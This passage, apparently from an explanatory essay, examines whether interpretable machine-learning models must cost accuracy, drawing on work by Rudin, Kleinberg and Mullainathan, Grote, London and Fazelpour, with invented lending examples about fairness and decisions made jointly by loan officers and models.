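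This is only an upper limit, and the real extra error may be much smaller. Dziugaite and colleagues note that if the full collection contains a nearly perfect model and the restricted one doesn't, the extra error can shrink faster for the full collection, which may cancel the advantage of restricting it. Deep neural networks fit the theory especially badly. Grote points out that they seem to keep improving as they get larger, even once they can memorise their training data, and there is no widely accepted explanation for this. So even when data are scarce, a developer can't assume that a smaller model will do better on new cases than a larger one, and has to test both.

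A restriction can also increase computing time. Suppose the lender wants a rule with three alternatives, such as "approve anyone with a long history and a steady income, or a guarantor and no late payments, or savings and low card use". Under a standard assumption, no method can always find a good rule of this form quickly when there are many features. But the same rule can be rewritten as eight conditions, all of which an applicant must meet, such as "a long history or a guarantor or savings". A computer can learn long lists of such conditions quickly if some rule of the original form fits the data perfectly. The list may be too long to read, and learning it takes more past cases, but insisting on the short form could leave the lender without a good model.

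Dziugaite and colleagues assume that somebody decides, without looking at the training data, which models count as interpretable. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the common practice among developers of training a model, reading it and rejecting it if it makes no sense.

### Records with meaningful features

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, such as tables of records with naturally meaningful features like age or number of late payments. She writes that when such data is carefully prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones.

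One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included repair tickets in free text and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. When the data were held constant, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models then led the team to correct problems in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced, which improved performance significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse.

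This is good evidence that reading a model during development can improve accuracy. It is weaker evidence for using the readable model afterwards, because a team could use a simple model to correct its data and then train a complex one on the corrected version. In the grid project the simple models still did best, but we can't conclude from one project that they usually do.

Rudin also compares COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The two are equally accurate. That is a strong reason not to buy COMPAS, but it doesn't rule out a complex model that beats the three rules. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones seem about equally accurate at predicting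 reoffending, for many types of crime.

A possible explanation is that tables of human behaviour are noisy. Suppose random events, such as an illness, reverse the outcome for a share q of borrowers, whatever their records say. A model that would otherwise have an error of e then has an error of

q + (1 − 2q) × e

Without noise, two models might have errors of 5% and 15%. If q is 30%, their errors become 32% and 36%, so the gap falls from ten percentage points to four. With a margin of five points, the noise brings the worse model into the set of accurate models.

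Researchers often call this set the Rashomon set. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the *Rashomon ratio* as the set's size divided by the size of the whole collection. It proposes using the set's size to show that a simpler accurate model exists before anyone searches for it. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noisier data lead to larger ratios because of the way practitioners train models. They report that ratios are often large for data on criminal justice, healthcare and lending, and conclude that this helps explain why simple models there are often as accurate as black boxes. A large set makes it more likely that one of its models is readable but doesn't guarantee it, and the proofs that simpler models exist rely on further assumptions.

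Semenova and colleagues also found reasons to expect the models in the set to disagree with one another more as noise increases. This matters to applicants because a lender could switch from Model C to an equally accurate points score without losing accuracy, but some people who would have got a loan would no longer get one.

Direct comparisons have had mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues (2011) on 16 drug-research tasks. On average, random forests beat the main readable method by less than five percentage points in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The 2025 paper calls this a limited penalty, but an average near the top of that range would be as large as the gap between Models A and C. The comparison is also too old to show how today's methods rank.

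Interpretable models were less accurate in some of the medical examples from earlier sections, but not all. Caruana and colleagues' additive model of pneumonia deaths did slightly better than a random forest. But logistic regression fell well short of a neural network on another pneumonia dataset, as did a decision tree in Herm and colleagues' heart disease task. Tabular data therefore often allow a model that is both accurate and readable, particularly if the developer tries more than single decision trees and linear models, but a lender has to check whether its own records do.

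### Images and language

The case for simple models is much weaker when the inputs are pixels or words. A pixel has no meaning of its own, so a short formula over pixels has little information to use. In Herm and colleagues' test on brain scans, the decision tree was 31 percentage points less accurate than the neural network, and linear regression was less accurate still. Grote, who favours interpretable models in medicine, accepts that regression models and decision trees are unlikely to match a deep network that does a clinical task extremely well.

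Rudin's answer is to build some interpretability into the network. BagNet, one of two attempts Grote describes, divides an image into small patches and adds up the evidence from each, so people can see which patches supported a diagnosis. It performed nearly as well as the best networks on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. But only its last step is decomposable, because a deep network still produces the evidence for each patch.

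The other attempt, by Barnett and colleagues (2021), used breast X-rays. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some training images, and the network learned typical examples from them. It judges a new image by comparing parts of it with those examples, much as a radiologist might. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how well an unrestricted network would have done on the same images, so nobody can say how much accuracy was lost by making the network interpretable.

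Small differences in benchmark accuracy between leading image models may not be real. Grote cites a review by Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), which found that the scores of the top 10% of models in one medical benchmark were noisy when the models were tested elsewhere. Giving up half a point of benchmark accuracy might therefore not harm patients, but this reasoning doesn't extend to a drop of 31 points.

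The alternatives are even worse for language, where no small tree or short formula comes close to a language model at producing text. Developers can make the network itself easier to analyze, as OpenAI did with its sparse-weight networks, but those networks are also less capable.

### Simplicity and disadvantaged groups

People sometimes accept a less accurate model because they expect a simple rule to be fairer. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, simplifying a model can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

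They consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts a fixed share of them. *Efficiency* is the average true value of the people accepted, for example their chance of repaying. *Equity* is the share of them who come from a disadvantaged group. The main assumptions are:

- Among people with the same features, group membership makes no difference to true value.
- The higher the true value, the more advantaged people there are for each disadvantaged person.
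- No two different sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence.
- A simple model sorts people into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does. It gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value, and at least one cell mixes people of different true values.

The theorem is that, for every such model, some other rule does at least as well on both efficiency and equity whatever share of applicants the decision-maker accepts, and strictly better on both for some shares.

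Suppose a lender has 200 applicants and enough money for 60 loans:

| Long history | Steady income | Chance of repaying | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 60 | 20 |
| Yes | No | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| No | No | 20% | 10 | 40 |

A simple model that uses only credit history can't distinguish between the 120 people with a long history, so the lender picks 60 of them at random. On average, 48 of the 60 repay and 20 are disadvantaged. The lender can improve on this by first accepting the 20 disadvantaged people who have both a long history and a steady income, then filling the other 40 places at random from the remaining 100.

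| Rule | Loans repaid | Loans to disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 48 | 20 |
| History only, but the 20 strongest disadvantaged applicants first | 49 | 28 |
| History and income, ignoring group | 54 | 15 |

The last row shows a limit on the theorem. In this example, a more complex model that ignores group membership is more efficient than the simple one but less equitable. The rule that improves both efficiency and equity treats two people with identical records differently because of their group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that this is standard practice for some kinds of disadvantage, such as where someone grew up, but the law may forbid it for others. So a lender that replaced Model A with Model C couldn't assume that disadvantaged applicants would benefit.

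Their second theorem, which doesn't depend on favouring anyone, shows that hiding information can create a motive to discriminate. In the example, advantaged people with a long history repay 82.5% of the time and disadvantaged people with a long history 75%, because fewer of them have a steady income. A lender that sees only the history and cares only about repayment therefore has a reason to prefer the advantaged group. If it also saw their incomes, knowing their group wouldn't help it predict repayment any better. Kleinberg and Mullainathan mention a field experiment by Agan and Starr, in which racial gaps in employers' responses to job applications grew after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

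The theorems don't cover every readable model. Model A fits the definition of simplicity, but a weighted sum like Model B generally doesn't, because people can reach the same score with quite different records. The theorems also assume that the decision-maker knows the true average for each cell, so they leave out the advantage a restriction can have when data are scarce. Finally, they consider only the rule itself, so they don't count the benefit when a simple rule helps an auditor find and remove a biased feature.

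### When should anyone pay?

The philosopher London (2019) argues that in medicine, accuracy and reliability matter more than explanation. As Grote reports the argument, doctors have long used treatments that work without knowing why they work. Medical knowledge is incomplete, and machine learning picks up associations, not causes, so a causal story about a model's output is often misleading. London therefore wants models to be judged like other medical interventions, preferably by randomised trials, and holds that nobody needs to understand a model if patients do better with it.

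According to Fazelpour, Babic and colleagues (2021) think accuracy may come first in diagnosis, but interpretability should come first in allocating scarce resources, where some lost accuracy may be "the price we pay for procedural fairness". Grote adds that, on their account, a fair triage system has to use clinically meaningful variables.

The distinction makes sense because a patient with a suspected tumour mostly wants the right answer, while someone refused an intensive care bed can also complain about how the hospital decided. But accuracy matters in allocation too, since every mistaken refusal harms somebody. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results, which are about allocation, suggest that disadvantaged people may bear much of this harm. Procedural fairness doesn't always require a simple model, since a hospital can exclude meaningless variables from a complex one.

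Grote replies to London that a hospital can learn less from a trial of a model than from a trial of a drug. If a trial includes the relevant kinds of patients, doctors can often expect a drug to have a similar effect elsewhere, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting eye disease from photographs outperformed specialists during development, but when clinics in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many of the images impossible to grade. Grote also objects that London's approach leaves clinicians with little to do but defer to the model, and that a model that performs well on average may still be wrong about a particular patient.

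The Thai example shows that hospitals need to test models under local conditions, but not that a readable model would have worked any better on dark photographs. London could answer this objection by asking for more trials in more places. The asthma case is harder for London to answer, because a trial could have exposed that fault only by sending patients with asthma home. This is a reason to read a model before a trial, but it doesn't settle which model the hospital should use afterwards.

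Grote would rather have a model whose behaviour people understand and that stays stable across settings than one that performs very well under some conditions and fails badly under others. Most people would agree if those were the options, but whether readable models are more stable is an empirical question, as Grote acknowledges, and the earlier evidence on this was mixed.

Members of the public seem to draw a similar line to Babic and colleagues. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days. They voted on three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios, and valued explainability as much or more in the two others. One reason they wanted explanations was that people could learn from them and improve their prospects.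 That is close to recourse, which a lender can often provide without a simpler model. The vote is therefore evidence of what people want, but not evidence that giving up accuracy is the best way to provide it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys of 2,475 people, who rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce.

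### A less accurate model and better decisions

London disagrees with Babic and colleagues about when to give up accuracy, but Fazelpour thinks both mistakenly assume that a trade-off between two properties of a *model* is also a trade-off between the *values* people care about. The lender values Model C's accuracy only because it wants correct decisions. If a loan officer makes the final decisions, whether they are correct depends on her as well as on the model.

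Fazelpour draws on research on teams, which finds that a group's performance doesn't depend strongly on its members' individual ability. A team can do better with a weaker member whose strengths differ from everyone else's. Similarly, a less accurate model could lead to more accurate decisions if the officer is better at catching its mistakes.

Suppose an officer decides on 1,000 loans, with these invented results:

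| Model | Right alone | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Right together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 830 | 10 | 10 | 830 (83.0%) |
| B, if reading it helps her | 810 | 40 | 10 | 840 (84.0%) |
| B, if reading it distracts her | 810 | 15 | 10 | 815 (81.5%) |
| C, with warnings about unusual cases | 830 | 30 | 10 | 850 (85.0%) |

If she can see how Model B reaches its scores, she may notice when it has missed something, such as the fact that a late payment was the bank's error. If she corrects 40 of its mistakes this way, the lender makes ten more correct decisions than with Model C, even though Model B is less accurate on its own.

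The result reverses if the formula distracts her. Model B starts with 20 fewer correct answers than Model C, so if she spoils ten right answers with each model, she has to correct 20 more errors with Model B than with Model C to get the same number of correct decisions. If she corrects only 15 errors with Model B instead of 40, the lender ends up with 15 fewer correct decisions than with Model C.

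Fazelpour's argument shows that the gain is possible, but not that it is likely. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its errors, and when models are better than people, the two together usually do worse than the model alone. Fazelpour acknowledges that some post-hoc explanations have made people less vigilant, but replies that this is a problem with particular techniques rather than with understanding in general. That's fair, though a lender has to choose a particular technique. The necessity test also applies to the last row of the table, since a warning might help the officer more than a readable model would.

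All of this applies only if a person really makes the decision. If the lender automates its refusals, or the officer always follows the model, Model C's 20 extra correct predictions become 20 extra correct decisions.

### Changes over time

A comparison on past data also leaves out what happens once people start using a model. Fazelpour cites Bansal and colleagues (2019) on how an update can make a model more accurate overall but worsen the decisions people make with it.

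Suppose an officer using a later version of Model C has learned that it often misjudges self-employed applicants, and that she can safely follow it for salaried ones. The model is right about 830 of 1,000 applicants. She corrects 25 errors, 20 of them for self-employed applicants, and spoils five right answers, so together they get 850 right. An update then fixes 30 errors, including those 20, but introduces 20 new ones among salaried applicants, whom she no longer checks. The model is now right about 840 applicants. She now corrects only five errors and still spoils five right answers, so together they also get 840 right, ten fewer than before the model improved. If she keeps overriding its predictions for the self-employed out of habit, she will spoil another 20 right answers.

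To avoid this, a developer can limit updates to models that still behave as users expect, even if a less familiar model would be more accurate. In Fazelpour's view, this gives up model accuracy for understanding and improves decisions over time. The example supports his argument about values, but not counting features or preferring trees. The officer learned how Model C behaves by working with it, and a developer can keep that behaviour stable without making any of its 500 trees easier to read.

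Fazelpour also thinks lenders and auditors need records of how well people decide with a model, which the usual documents about the model and its training data leave out. The lender's record would include how many of the model's errors the loan officers corrected and how many of its right answers they overrode, before and after each update. The lender could fill in those numbers only for approved loans, once the borrowers had repaid or defaulted.
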